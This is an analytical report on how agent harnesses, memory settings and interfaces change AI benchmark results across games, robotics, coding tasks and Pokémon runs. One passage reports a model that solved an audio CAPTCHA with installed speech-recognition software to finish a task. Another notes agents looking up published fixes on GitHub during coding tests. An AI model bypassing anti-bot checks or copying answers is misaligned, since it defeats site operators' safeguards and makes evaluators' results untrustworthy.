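*LMGAME-BENCH* also reports that the harness made results more stable in most games, as measured by the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). In Candy Crush, GPT-4.1's mean score rose from 101 to 182 with the harness, while its standard deviation fell from 120 to 29. For o4-mini, the mean rose from 111 to 487, but the standard deviation also rose, from 50 to 198. Its coefficient still fell slightly, from 45% to 41%, so a lower coefficient can reflect a higher mean rather than a smaller spread. Three runs are also too few to measure the coefficient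 or the mean well. In Super Mario Bros., where chance plays a larger part, results stayed erratic with the harness.

Researchers can also vary the wording of the prompt. For *LMGAME-BENCH*, two graduate students each wrote a prompt for the game 2048, and o4-mini averaged 4,432 points with one and 3,680 with the other. This gap is smaller than the standard deviation across runs, which was about 1,000 points. Automatic rewriting of the prompts narrowed the gaps between them by 34% to 64% for the three models tested. Since the original gaps were all smaller than the variation between runs, both the gaps and their narrowing may be due to chance.

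### Robot control, and whether results transfer

Anthropic's robotics tests apply this method outside games and show how much performance can depend on the kind of action the harness allows. Berman and colleagues gave models a simulated robot arm and kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on the stove. Under direct control, the model saw camera images and force readings and specified each movement of the gripper. The models completed between 0% and 5.5% of the tasks, and Claude Mythos Preview did best.

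In another condition, a trained robot policy called MolmoAct proposed each movement. MolmoAct is a separate neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into arm movements. The language model could accept, adjust or replace each proposal. Every language model did much better this way, but MolmoAct did better still on these tasks without a language model supervising it.

The higher score mostly reflects MolmoAct's ability, because MolmoAct can do the kitchen tasks. Astra's gain with the Provider Adapter is different, since the adapter can't play a game and whatever Astra achieved with it came from Astra. The combined score is still the relevant one for judging what a deployed system could do, and Berman and colleagues warn that testing a model in isolation will understate what it can do with a competent controller.

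To find out what the models themselves contributed, the researchers made three new tasks that MolmoAct never completed alone. Several models did better than MolmoAct on these tasks, and Mythos Preview solved a substantial share, probably helped by its readiness to override MolmoAct's proposals. On the familiar tasks, where MolmoAct was reliable, Mythos Preview had done worse than the older Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 because it overrode good proposals too often.

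Smaller changes to the interface also had large effects. Adding a cursor raised Mythos Preview's success on a set of ten tasks from 6% to 32%. The cursor was a red X that the model could move over the gripper camera's image to ask which object was at that point and how far away it was. Depth maps and object outlines conveyed similar information but made little difference, so how a harness presents information can evidently matter as much as whether it provides it.

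These tests gave the opposite result on memory from ARC-AGI-3. When the researchers deleted all but the first ten turns and the latest twelve or six, only Opus 4.6 became significantly worse, and some models improved. This is probably because the current image shows most of what a model needs to choose the arm's next movement, whereas in ARC-AGI-3 the player has to infer invisible rules from what happened earlier. The models controlling the arm still needed some history, because they stopped following basic conventions and went in circles when the researchers dropped the first turn.

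An ablation can show that a component caused a difference for the model and tasks tested, but not that it will help another model or another kind of task. Truncation contributed to Sol's poor results in puzzle games but had almost no effect on Mythos Preview's results in a kitchen environment. On the same tasks, replacing the walking robot's forward view with a camera behind it lowered Opus 4.6's score by 3.6 points and raised Mythos Preview's by 10.7.

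Findings can also become outdated as models improve. When Berman and colleagues replaced the arm's camera images with written descriptions, older Claude models did better, while Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly worse. The descriptions helped the older models, which had trouble reading positions from an image, but left out detail that the newer models could have used. A perception module like the one from 2025 might therefore add much less to a current model's score, at least where the image already contains what the model needs.

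### Help built for the benchmark

Transfer is hardest to judge when people design a harness with the test in mind. *ARC-AGI-3* reports results for the Duke harness, one of those that researchers built before the benchmark's launch. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87, but on BP35 the model scored 0% with and without it.

The researchers worked from the games ls20, ft09 and vc33. Their harness carried over almost perfectly to one new game, TR87, but not at all to another, BP35. The paper concludes that success on games the designers have seen does not carry over to games they haven't, but this example doesn't clearly support that. BP35 may simply be harder, so the failure there doesn't show that the harness was at fault.

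The example shows that testing a hand-built harness on only a few games can mislead. With this harness, Opus 4.6 would seem to have nearly mastered such games if it were tested only on TR87, and the harness would seem worthless if it were tested only on BP35. An average over many games would depend on how many of them suited the strategy the designers built in.

NVIDIA reported a larger jump for a newer model, Claude Opus 5, from a 30% baseline to 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a harness called AVO. The 100% is a score on the 25 public games, while the 30% is ARC Prize's official score on the 55 semi-private games, with a different reasoning setting and the Standard harness. NVIDIA cautions that the difference does not measure AVO's contribution.

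AVO is a coding agent with a persistent memory and a supervisor that redirects the main agent when progress stalls. NVIDIA first used it to speed up programs for graphics chips and later to play games. This is some evidence that the design is general, although NVIDIA wrote a new interface for the games.

A more useful comparison is with VISTA, which used Claude Code to run the same model, Opus 5, on the public games. VISTA also completed all 183 levels, in 7,542 actions, while AVO took 6,624, or 12% fewer. Finishing the games therefore did not require AVO's particular memory or supervisor. The difference in actions has no single known cause, because the two harnesses managed memory differently and VISTA's main configuration showed the model pictures, while AVO gave it text.

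### Which settings a benchmark should allow

ARC Prize first responded to OpenAI's July experiment by defending its standardized approach. François Chollet, who co-founded the organization and devised the ARC-AGI tests, then said that harnesses are not allowed if they are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, according to The Decoder. He said general API settings are acceptable if their developers did not create them for ARC-AGI-3 and every API user can turn them on.

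This rule allows OpenAI's two settings but not the Duke harness. AVO is harder to classify because it isn't an API setting, and NVIDIA developed the agent for other work but adapted its tools to the games. The Decoder took Chollet's statement as an admission that Sol's official score had put OpenAI at a disadvantage.

Chollet acknowledged that letting each company use its own settings creates "a potential parity issue", but considered this acceptable if the settings and costs are clearly reported. Even with clear reporting, a score with provider settings measures a company's memory engineering along with its model, and outsiders can't read the reasoning that OpenAI's system passes from turn to turn. The rule also depends on why a company developed a feature, and the company may be the only one that knows. However, OpenAI uses the same two settings in ChatGPT and Codex, so a test that forbids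 them measures the model under conditions that users of those products never encounter.

In September, ARC Prize decided to report both setups. It still believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness, and it treats performance with a developer's own context management as a separate question. Reporting both is better than choosing one, because comparing the scores shows how much worse a model does when it has to depend on its own notes and a truncated history.

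ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now defines both harnesses, but scores quoted elsewhere are not always labeled with the harness used. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score" in a sentence that does not name the harness.

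## Comparisons of whole harnesses on the same model

Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode differ in prompts, tools, memory and stopping rules at once. To measure how much the choice of harness matters, researchers use a crossed design, in which several models attempt the same tasks in several complete harnesses. This design can't identify which feature caused a difference, but it compares the agents that people choose between.

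Published studies disagree about how much the harness matters. Some find that it matters about as much as the model, but the study with the most reruns found that switching harnesses usually changed results little more than rerunning the same harness did.

### Gaps as large as those between models

Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-SWE-Bench*, gave agents 350 bug reports and feature requests from software projects in eight programming languages. They ran two models in five general-purpose harnesses, once each:

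| Harness | GLM 5.1 | Qwen 3.6-flash |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 73.4% | 66.0% |
| Hermes Agent | 71.1% | 62.6% |
| ZeroClaw | 70.3% | 58.3% |
| GenericAgent | 63.1% | 38.6% |
| nanobot | 60.9% | 47.4% |

The gap between the best and worst harness was 12.5 points for GLM and 27.4 for Qwen. Nine models run in OpenClaw scored between 48.6% and 78.0%, a gap of 29.4 points. The paper compares this gap with Qwen's, which makes the harness and the model look equally important.

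Both figures depend heavily on the weakest entries. Without Seed 2.0-mini, the models span 16.6 points. Without GenericAgent and nanobot, the harnesses span 7.7 points for Qwen and 3.1 for GLM. If the variation in the table is split into model, harness and interaction effects, the harness accounts for about half of the total, but only 18% when those two harnesses are left out.

Chance cannot explain the full gaps. If a rerun changed the outcome of 13% of the tasks, the best and worst of five identical harnesses would typically differ by about 3 points. The harnesses also rank in nearly the same order with both models, which would be unlikely by chance.

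How researchers connect a harness to a benchmark can affect its score more than the choice of harness. OpenClaw with GLM 5.1 scored 73.4% with the study's full adapter, the software that links the two, but 19.1% with a minimal one. The minimal adapter required the model to write its changes as a patch, which one wrong line number can make unusable, and the benchmark could not apply 69% of these patches. With the full adapter, the model edited the files directly, a program generated the patch, and under 1.5% of patches failed to apply. The 54-point difference is therefore not evidence that OpenClaw made the model better at programming.

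*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan et al., 2026) tested harnesses on office, data and programming workflows. In the first version, the average scores of six harnesses across eight models ranged from 52.4 for OpenClaw to 76.2 for NanoBot, a spread of 23.8 points. The current version has new tasks, ten models and seven harnesses. For nine of the models, scores with the best and worst harnesses differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points on the 274 general tasks. The tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose.

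The current version also reverses the first version's ranking of OpenClaw and Nanobot. OpenClaw now averages 66 points over the ten models and Nanobot 60, and Nanobot comes last with six of the models. The tasks, models and software releases all changed, so the reversal can't be attributed to any one of them, but it is a reason not to treat either ranking as lasting. With one run per combination, luck alone might separate the best and worst of seven equal harnesses by about 4 points. The smaller gaps are therefore weak evidence of a harness effect, while the 39-point gap is far too large to be luck.

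Leaderboards give a similar impression. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports gaps of up to 19.4 points between harnesses running the same model on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, compared with 22.8 points between Claude models in one harness. But different teams submitted those results, so the gaps also reflect differences in settings and in how carefully each team prepared its entry.

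### Reruns as a yardstick

Liu and Han tested whether switching harnesses changes a score more than repeating a run does. They ran seven models in three harnesses that programmers use. The simplest, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model a command line and keeps the full history until it no longer fits in the context window. Claude Code and OpenCode add tools for reading and editing files, much longer instructions and automatic compaction.

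The agents worked without internet access. In earlier runs with access, agents using DeepSeek and Qwen models looked up the published fix on GitHub in 71% of attempts, and Liu and Han discarded those results.

All seven models attempted the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The table gives the number passed in each run:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 36, 37, 36 | 38 |
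| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21, 20 | 24, 23 | 27, 27 |
| HY4-Preview | 26, 24 | 23, 24 | 21, 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 22 | 21, 23 | 19 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 20, 18 | 22, 19 | 18, 18 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17, 18 | 19 (of 43), 20 | 17, 14 (of 44) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15, 13 | 11, 10 | 11, 11 |

Each harness came first with two models, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent tied on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The harnesses' average scores across the models were within 1.5 points of one another, and none of the differences was statistically significant. A single run can mislead. With HY4-Preview, mini-SWE-agent led OpenCode by five tasks, or 11 points, in the first run, but all three harnesses passed 24 tasks in the second.

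Forty-five tasks are too few to show that two harnesses are equally good, so Liu and Han also ran four of the models on the other 447 tasks, of which 445 could normally be scored:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (391 tasks) | 93.1% | 95.1% | 93.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.7%, 80.9% | 82.7%, 84.0% | 82.9%, 84.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.3% | 78.2% | 70.1% |
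| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 71.5%, 70.3% | 69.7% | 66.6% |

Four models and three pairs of harnesses give twelve comparisons. In eight of them, the whole 90% confidence interval lies within 5 points of zero, so a larger difference is unlikely. The other four compare OpenCode with Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent on the two Qwen models. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differ by 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2.

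Differences within a 5-point bound can still matter. Claude Opus 5.5 failed 19 of the 391 tasks in Claude Code and 27 in mini-SWE-agent. The gap is not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but if it were real, it would mean 30% fewer failures with Claude Code. A single run on a test of this size could not reliably confirm or refute one vendor's advertised gain of 2.4 points over Claude Code.

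Liu and Han also counted the tasks whose outcome changed. On the 45 hard tasks, a median of 13% changed on a rerun, 13% with a different harness and 26% with a different model. This count is a poor test for a small overall advantage, since a harness could gain 5% of tasks and lose 2% without changing more outcomes than a rerun does. It is a better test of whether different harnesses solve different tasks. On the two Qwen models, there were 12 cases in which exactly one of a pair of harnesses solved a given task in each of the two runs. It was the same harness both times in only five of them, about what chance would produce.

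The agents also edited similar sets of files. On a scale where 1 means two attempts changed exactly the same source files, pairs of attempts averaged 0.80 when the same setup was rerun, 0.79 when the harness changed and 0.74 when the model changed. The differences are small because most of these tasks require changes to only one file.

The findings also hold for at least two other kinds of work. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash ran 400 spreadsheet tasks twice in each harness, and the intervals exclude a difference of more than 2 points between harnesses. On 150 data-analysis questions, Claude Code ranked first among the harnesses in one run and last in the next.

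### When the choice did matter

The clearest exception is OpenCode with Qwen3.8-27B, which trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points on the larger task set. Much of the deficit probably comes from a limit on the length of a single reply:

1. Qwen sometimes reasons at great length before acting. OpenCode cuts off a reply at 32,000 tokens, which can happen in the middle of the reasoning.
2. Claude Code also cuts off long replies, but it then prompts the model to continue. This happened in 52 attempts, and only one of them ended at the limit.
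3. OpenCode does not prompt the model to continue. The limit ended 34 of its attempts, of which 33 failed, and in 32 the agent had not changed any files.

When Liu and Han left out tasks on which either harness had hit a limit, the deficit roughly halved, to between 3 and 5 points. Raising OpenCode's limit to 131,000 tokens on the affected tasks increased successful attempts from 86 to 99 out of 146. That gain is just short of statistical significance (p = 0.076), so the explanation is plausible but unproven. Harness-Bench provides some independent support, because it set the reply limit to the maximum each model allows and found that OpenCode was Qwen3.8-27B's best harness.

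OpenCode did best with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, leading mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hard tasks. The direction was the same across two runs in each harness, but Liu and Han do not identify a cause. The lead is the largest of 21 differences on those tasks, so luck probably exaggerates it. On the 445 easier tasks, the two harnesses were less than 2 points apart with this model.

Costs differed more than pass rates, though again only for some models. The most expensive harness cost 8% more per attempt than the cheapest with Claude Opus 5.5, and three to four times as much with GLM-5.3-Flash. With GLM-5.3-Flash, a solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, but Claude Code's pass rate was not detectably higher.

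Most of the cost comes from resending the instructions and accumulated history with every request. Claude Code's instructions and tool descriptions take up 16,600 tokens, OpenCode's 7,000 and mini-SWE-agent's 800. Despite its short prompt, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, because the model took more steps and accumulated a longer history. It averaged 141 steps in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code.

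More elaborate versions of a harness may not help either. Claude Opus 5 passed 35 or 36 of the 45 hard tasks in the current Claude Code and 34 in a release from a year earlier, which cost less than half as much to run. According to Liu and Han, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) tested 35 consecutive releases of one harness with the same model and found no significant gain in score, while token use nearly doubled.

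### METR's own harnesses against Claude Code and Codex

In February 2026, METR compared harnesses by time horizon, the length of task an agent completes half the time. METR normally uses two harnesses of its own, and critics had suggested that commercial products would produce longer horizons.

METR compared Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with the same model in ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex with GPT-5 in Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop of actions and observations. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice, several propose actions, and others rate the proposals before the harness carries out the best one. When METR resampled the results many times, Claude Code had a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of samples, and Codex had a longer one than Triframe in 14.5%.

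Neither difference is statistically significant. The first result is almost exactly even, and the second, if anything, favors Triframe. But these percentages show only the direction of a difference, not how large it might be, so they are much weaker evidence of equality than a narrow interval around zero would be. METR's preliminary results suggested that Opus did better in ReAct than in Triframe, and that GPT-5 did better in Triframe. Each commercial product was therefore compared with what seemed to be METR's better harness for that model.

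METR tested several possible objections. Quadrupling Claude Code's budget to 32 million tokens barely changed its time horizon, so it had not just run out of tokens. METR also rescored some correct answers that its software had rejected for extra spaces or line breaks.

Codex and Claude Code are designed for use with a person present. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to do more work, with no user there to accept. METR thought additional prompting not to give up early might moderately improve both products. Developers have replaced both models since the test, so the test is only indirect evidence about current agents.

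### Why the best harness depends on the model

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, crossed five models with four harnesses on three sets of tasks, and also tested Claude in Claude Code and GPT in Codex. On 63 difficult command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, the two strongest models changed places:

| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude minus GPT (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
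| OpenHands | 57.1% | 49.2% | +7.9 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 34.9% | 52.4% | −17.5 |
| PI | 30.2% | 60.3% | −30.2 |
| openJiuwen | 41.3% | 54.0% | −12.7 |

Claude leads by only five tasks in OpenHands, which could easily be luck because each combination ran once. So the study does not establish that Claude is better than GPT in any of these harnesses. There is much stronger evidence that the gap between the two models depends on the harness. The gap shifts by 38 points between OpenHands and PI, about three standard errors even if the four scores are treated as independent.

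A company's own harness did not always give its model the highest score. Claude Code gave Claude its highest score on two of the three task sets, but on the third, Terminal-Bench, it scored 7.9 points lower than OpenHands. Codex never gave GPT its highest score, while PI did so on two of the sets. On Terminal-Bench, PI cost $4.66 per task, while DeepSeek Harness cost $19.94 and scored 8 points lower.

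In matched runs, Li and colleagues found that models started almost all repairs themselves, but could do so only if the harness reported the problem in a usable form. Kimi K3, for example, had to move text in an image. It started the image editor GIMP without an instruction to close it. PI sets no default time limit on commands, so the command never returned, and the run ended after 40 minutes with no output file. openJiuwen stopped the same kind of command after five minutes and returned an error. Kimi then identified the mistake, checked the image and completed the task.

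The same harness setting can suit some models and hurt the performance of others. PI sets no time limit on commands, which matters less for a model that sets its own, as GPT did on more than half of its commands in PI. OpenHands ends a run after repeated identical failures. This happened in 55 runs, and in 48 of them Kimi had repeated an editing command with a required part missing. The same mistake did less damage in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing files.

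The results also depended on how each harness handled replies that reached the length limit. PI ended the run, while openJiuwen kept the model's partial reasoning and asked it to continue. openJiuwen resumed 100 runs this way, and 48 of them went on to earn some credit. This and OpenCode's difficulties with Qwen suggest that a few lines of error handling can matter more than a harness's general design.

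Kimi did best in openJiuwen on all three task sets, by 5.6 to 11.1 points, but not all of this lead is due to how well the harness suits the model. Li and colleagues assembled the openJiuwen agent themselves from a software framework, and on two of the task sets they added a reminder of the remaining time. Errors at the model's provider also cut off 25 of Kimi's 62 Terminal-Bench runs in PI, and the researchers counted these as failures. Liu and Han would have excluded such runs.

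A harness can also raise a score by encouraging behavior that its operator might not want. In one task, GPT-6 Astra encountered a CAPTCHA, a test meant to block automated visitors, and asked the user to complete it. PI and DeepSeek Harness ended the run with a score of zero. openJiuwen sent an automatic instruction to continue, and the model then installed speech-recognition software, solved the audio version of the test and earned full marks.

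### Do stronger models need the harness less?

A capable model might make up for a poor harness by using the command line to read a file when no reading tool exists, or by setting its own time limits. The gap between harnesses should then shrink as models improve. Claw-SWE-Bench fits this pattern, with a gap of 27.4 points for the weaker model and 12.5 for the stronger one. Harness-Bench fits it too, as higher-scoring models generally varied less between harnesses.

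Qwen3.8-27B's 39-point gap there arose partly because the model called file-reading tools that Goose does not have. Other models used Goose's command line instead. But in the runs that Yao and colleagues inspected, these calls occurred on only 33 of 261 tasks. Even if they had caused complete failure every time, they would explain at most about a third of the gap.

Hu and colleagues tested the idea with five Qwen and five DeepSeek models in mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. On 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software repairs, OpenCode's advantage fell from about 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest. For DeepSeek, the advantage was small with the weakest model, larger with the middle ones, and 0.6 points with the strongest. Each combination was run only once, so the drop for Qwen, taken by itself, could be due to chance.

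Arithmetic explains part of such a pattern. Suppose a better harness doubles every model's odds of success (the ratio of successes to failures). A 50% pass rate would rise to 67%, a 90% rate to 95%, and a 5% rate to 10%. Models in the middle would gain the most percentage points even though the odds doubled for every model.

This does not account for all of the shrinkage. On the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, Hu and colleagues found that using OpenHands instead of mini-SWE-agent added 13.6 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 5.5 for the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet. Those gains multiply the odds of solving a task by 1.8 and 1.3, so the benefit shrank in odds as well as in points, although this is only one pair of older models.

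On more open-ended work, stronger models benefited more from elaborate harnesses. ProgramBench gives an agent a program it can run, but not the source code, and asks it to write a complete program that behaves the same way. On a sample of 70 tasks, only the latest models consistently did better in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent. On all 200 tasks, Qwen3.7-Max scored 42.9 in mini-SWE-agent, which is a simple harness, and 51.7 in OpenCode and 52.3 in Claude Code, which are more elaborate. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also scored higher in both elaborate harnesses, with little difference between them.

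Hu and colleagues then added components to mini-SWE-agent one at a time. Better file tools raised the two models' scores by 4.6 and 3.5 points. Helper agents designed for this kind of task, for example to compare the new program's behavior with the original's, added 5.9 and 4.5 points. Helper agents with general software roles lowered the scores, so the gain came partly from the researchers' understanding of the task, not merely from using more agents. That understanding may not transfer to other work.

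The results do not show that the harness generally matters less for better models. Claude Opus 5 was one of the strongest models in the study by Li and colleagues, yet it had the largest gap between harnesses on Terminal-Bench, at 27 points. The gap most plausibly shrinks as models improve on familiar repair tasks, where strong models already succeed often and may have had task-specific training. Harder tasks leave more room for a harness to help, if the model can use what it offers.

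### Why the results disagree

Chance variation in single runs explains some of the conflicting results, but only where the differences are small. It can produce a gap of 3 or 4 points between harnesses on a few hundred tasks, and a larger one on 45 tasks, but not the 27-point gap in Claw-SWE-Bench or the 39-point gap in Harness-Bench.

The choice of harnesses is a larger part of the explanation. Liu and Han chose three mature coding harnesses and checked that each worked properly in the test, but OpenCode initially could not download its search program without internet access. Its score with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on the hard tasks was 11 points lower then than with the program installed in advance, a gap as large as many published harness effects. Studies that include general-purpose assistants, new adapters or runs lost to provider errors will find larger gaps. Those gaps matter to anyone using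 the same software in the same way, but they are not evidence that one well-functioning coding harness is much better than another.

The baseline harness matters for the same reason. mini-SWE-agent is simple, but it returns errors to the model and keeps the entire history until the context window is full, so replacing it with Claude Code mostly gives the model another way to do what it could already do. By contrast, replacing ARC-AGI-3's Standard harness with one that retains reasoning adds something the model lacked.

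The kind of task may also explain why memory settings matter so much in ARC-AGI-3 while the choice of harness matters so little in software repair. A coding agent saves its work in files. If it forgets why it changed a function, it can read the function again, run the tests and see what still fails. In a puzzle game without a notes file, the agent's theory about the rules exists only in its context. This is an inference, and none of these studies tests it directly.

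Some of their results are consistent with it. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code appears to have sent the model's earlier reasoning back to it, while mini-SWE-agent kept very little of the model's own text. Yet Claude Code passed 41 of 90 attempts and mini-SWE-agent passed 38, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, Liu and Han inferred from token counts that Claude Code kept the reasoning, and the two harnesses differ in many other ways.

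On ProgramBench, Hu and colleagues also found that adding context compression lowered the two models' scores, by 4.9 and 3.9 points. Part of the agent's task was to discover how the original program behaved, and its observations were in the files only if it wrote them down. Agents could rerun the original program, but they took far fewer steps with compression, so they may have stopped too early.

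A direct test would vary memory and task separately. Researchers could delete a coding agent's reasoning after every turn while leaving its files intact. They could also give an agent in a puzzle game a file for notes while still deleting its reasoning. If the explanation is right, the coding agent should lose little performance, and the game-playing agent should recover much of what it lost.

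## Long runs watched in public

Most of the tests described so far end within hours, but a few agents have worked on a single task for weeks in front of an audience. The best known play Pokémon on the streaming site Twitch, usually the 1990s role-playing game Pokémon Red or the nearly identical Pokémon Blue. The player explores towns, caves and buildings, trains a team of creatures, earns a badge from each of eight gym leaders, and then crosses a cave called Victory Road to reach the last battles. Children finish these games, and players can undo most mistakes. The game mostly waits for the next button press, so slow replies do little harm.

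Anthropic promoted Pokémon as a test when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. David Hershey, an Anthropic employee, runs the stream ClaudePlaysPokemon and built its harness. Viewers usually measure progress in steps, each of which can contain several button presses.

### Three models in one harness

In *Research Notes* (2025), an anonymous author describes running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 through the opening of Pokémon Red. The harness was nearly identical for all three, apart from the format of the information each model received. It began as a basic version of Hershey's, and the author added help as problems appeared.

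The models had great difficulty recognizing what was on the screen. In the first room, all three usually walked to a bed or a plant, confidently identified it as the staircase, and wandered for 50 to 70 actions before stumbling on the real one. The author overlaid each screenshot with coordinates and marked blocked tiles in red and open ones in cyan. The models then navigated somewhat better, but they still tried to walk through red squares and searched for doors in open ground.

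The models also needed a line of text, read from the game's memory, that named their current location. They made up a location when the line was missing, and sometimes disputed the line when it was there, until the prompt included an instruction to trust it absolutely.

False beliefs could last for hundreds of actions. o3 once misjudged the position of three Poké Balls by a couple of tiles and kept searching the wrong spot, although the screen showed nothing there. Another time it spent 800 actions and about $100 on something it had mistaken for a Pokémon Center, the building where players heal their team. The author thought that o3 remembered its context best of the three models, and that this made matters worse because it also remembered its mistakes. Claude 3.7 gave up false beliefs sooner. Sinha and colleagues had found that earlier errors did not affect reasoning models on a simple adding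 task. But o3 is a reasoning model and its earlier mistakes did affect it, so the finding may not apply to mistaken beliefs about a place.

The last addition was a critic, a second call to the model whenever the harness summarized the history. Its instructions were to look for signs that the player was stuck and to offer hints. It helped on balance, but it sometimes repeated false claims from the main conversation as true.

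These are one person's observations, without counts or repeated full runs. They show what went wrong and what help the author found necessary, but they aren't enough to rank the models. The author was not convinced that Gemini was meaningfully better than Claude in the same harness.

### Gemini's early win

Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue in May 2025. A month earlier, it had got nearly twice as far as Claude 3.7 in about a third as many actions. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* (Bradshaw, 2025) compared the two harnesses. Both supplied strategic advice, annotated screenshots, facts from the game's memory, notes, summaries, a critic and a way to find paths.

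Gemini's harness also supplied a text map and more detailed labels. The labels identified trees that the player can cut down, which block the way at several points. Claude could not tell these apart from ordinary trees. Claude's path-finding tool could only walk to a tile on the current screen, while Gemini's could plan a route across a whole map it had already explored.

Joel Z, the software engineer who developed the Gemini stream and is not affiliated with Google, changed the harness during the run. On April 14 he added the path-finding helper, a second copy of Gemini instructed to follow a standard search algorithm, and Gemini then solved a maze that had held it up. He attributed Gemini's lead to a better framework and asked people not to treat the run as a benchmark.

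### Claude's long stalls

Claude Opus 4.5 began its run in late 2025. It took 29,000 steps to reach Silph Co., an office tower, and then more than 50,000 to get through it. To progress, it needed a key card lying on the floor, but it treated items on the ground as worthless, and when it noticed the card at all, it often mistook it for a person. It checked the same floors for weeks until it picked up the card for no apparent reason. It then spent another 112,000 steps in a mansion with switches and moving barriers.

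In Victory Road, the player has to push boulders onto switches in the floor. Opus 4.5 was still stuck there when Opus 4.6 replaced it in February 2026. Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road in only about 30,000 steps, but then it also got stuck there for months.

Observers disagree about why. One viewer said Opus 4.6 could not see the switches and solved the first puzzle by pushing the boulder onto every tile it could reach. Another said the model saw the odd-looking tile but dismissed it as decoration. This viewer also reported that the model once wrote down what a switch looked like, used the note in later puzzles, and then deleted it while tidying its memory files. A sharper image would fix the problem only if the first account is right.

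Opus 4.7 finished the game in May 2026 with a modified harness. The model could now zoom in on parts of the screen, store screenshots, and press more buttons in one step, but Hershey had by then removed the critic, some visual hints and much of the general advice that earlier models received.

Opus 4.7 recognized the switches without zooming in, so the model's vision probably mattered more than the zoom tool. Luck also helped, because early in the game the model had thrown away the item that teaches a creature to dig out of a cave, and digging out would have reset the boulder puzzles. Claude 3.7 had dug its way back to the start of a cave called Mt. Moon more than 100 times. But nobody ran Opus 4.6 in the new harness, so the separate contributions of the model, the harness and luck are unknown.

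Over the same period, Joel Z removed help from Gemini's harness in stages, after criticism of the first win. By about March 2026, Gemini had finished Blue without the text map, the ready-made helpers for paths and boulder puzzles, or advance information about which tiles it could cross. It could still write Python programs to find paths. Because the models changed too, these wins show that newer versions of Gemini needed less help, but not how much each kind of help had contributed.

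Finishing the game does not by itself show general ability. A small neural network trained specifically on Pokémon Red finished it in February 2025, as Bradshaw notes. In September 2026, a developer reported that Jev, a decision model that is not a language model, had finished Red in under a week. *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* (Downing, 2026) reports that Jev picked each move from a list of choices and that Claude Opus 5 coached it when it got stuck.

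### Playing from the screen alone

In June 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had finished Pokémon FireRed, a 2004 remake of Red, using raw screenshots with no maps, navigation aids or extra information from the game. OpenAI reported in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had also finished FireRed with a vision-only harness. In VideoGameBench a year earlier, models given only images rarely got past the opening of any game.

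Anthropic did not publish the harness, the number of steps, the cost or the number of attempts. A Pokémon fan, Qingze Hu, therefore built a harness to match the description. Hu, in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* (2026), describes all of it:

1. On each turn, Fable 5 receives one screenshot, with nothing drawn on it, and the text of its own notes.
2. It can press a short sequence of buttons and rewrite its notes. It has no other tools.
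3. Every 20 turns, the harness replaces the conversation with a summary that the model has written. The notes survive unchanged.
4. A prompt of about 350 words gives general advice, such as trying something else after a few failures. It also tells the model not to rely on its memory of Pokémon games.

In a single run on July 13, Fable 5 played a Chinese fan translation of FireRed and won the first badge after 1,785 decisions, at a cost of $65.40. When the run ended at the limit of 2,000 turns, the model had beaten four more trainers on the next route, and the total cost was $73.50.

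Hu concludes that finishing the game is now a question of budget, and expects it to take tens of thousands of turns and a few thousand dollars. The run's figures allow a wider range. Extrapolating from the one badge earned out of eight suggests about 14,000 turns and $520. Extrapolating from the game's internal clock, which had advanced 19 minutes out of the roughly 25 hours a human player takes, suggests about 158,000 turns and $5,800. Both estimates assume a steady pace, which is unsafe given Opus 4.6's results. Hu's experiment confirms that Fable 5 can play competently with a minimal harness, but only Anthropic's run is evidence that it can finish the game.

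### How much the models had memorized

Models are trained on the many Pokémon walkthroughs on the internet, and the logs of Hu's run show that this helped Fable 5 plan ahead. On turn 78, just after choosing its first creature, it wrote in its notes that its rival would pick Charmander and start a battle. It also planned to walk to the next city, collect an item called Oak's Parcel from the shop and bring it back. The game did not mention the parcel until turn 219.

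The prompt's instruction not to use such knowledge had little effect. The model followed it in one respect, by waiting for the screen to confirm what it expected. But it would be hard to recognize a dialog box or a health bar without knowing something about games.

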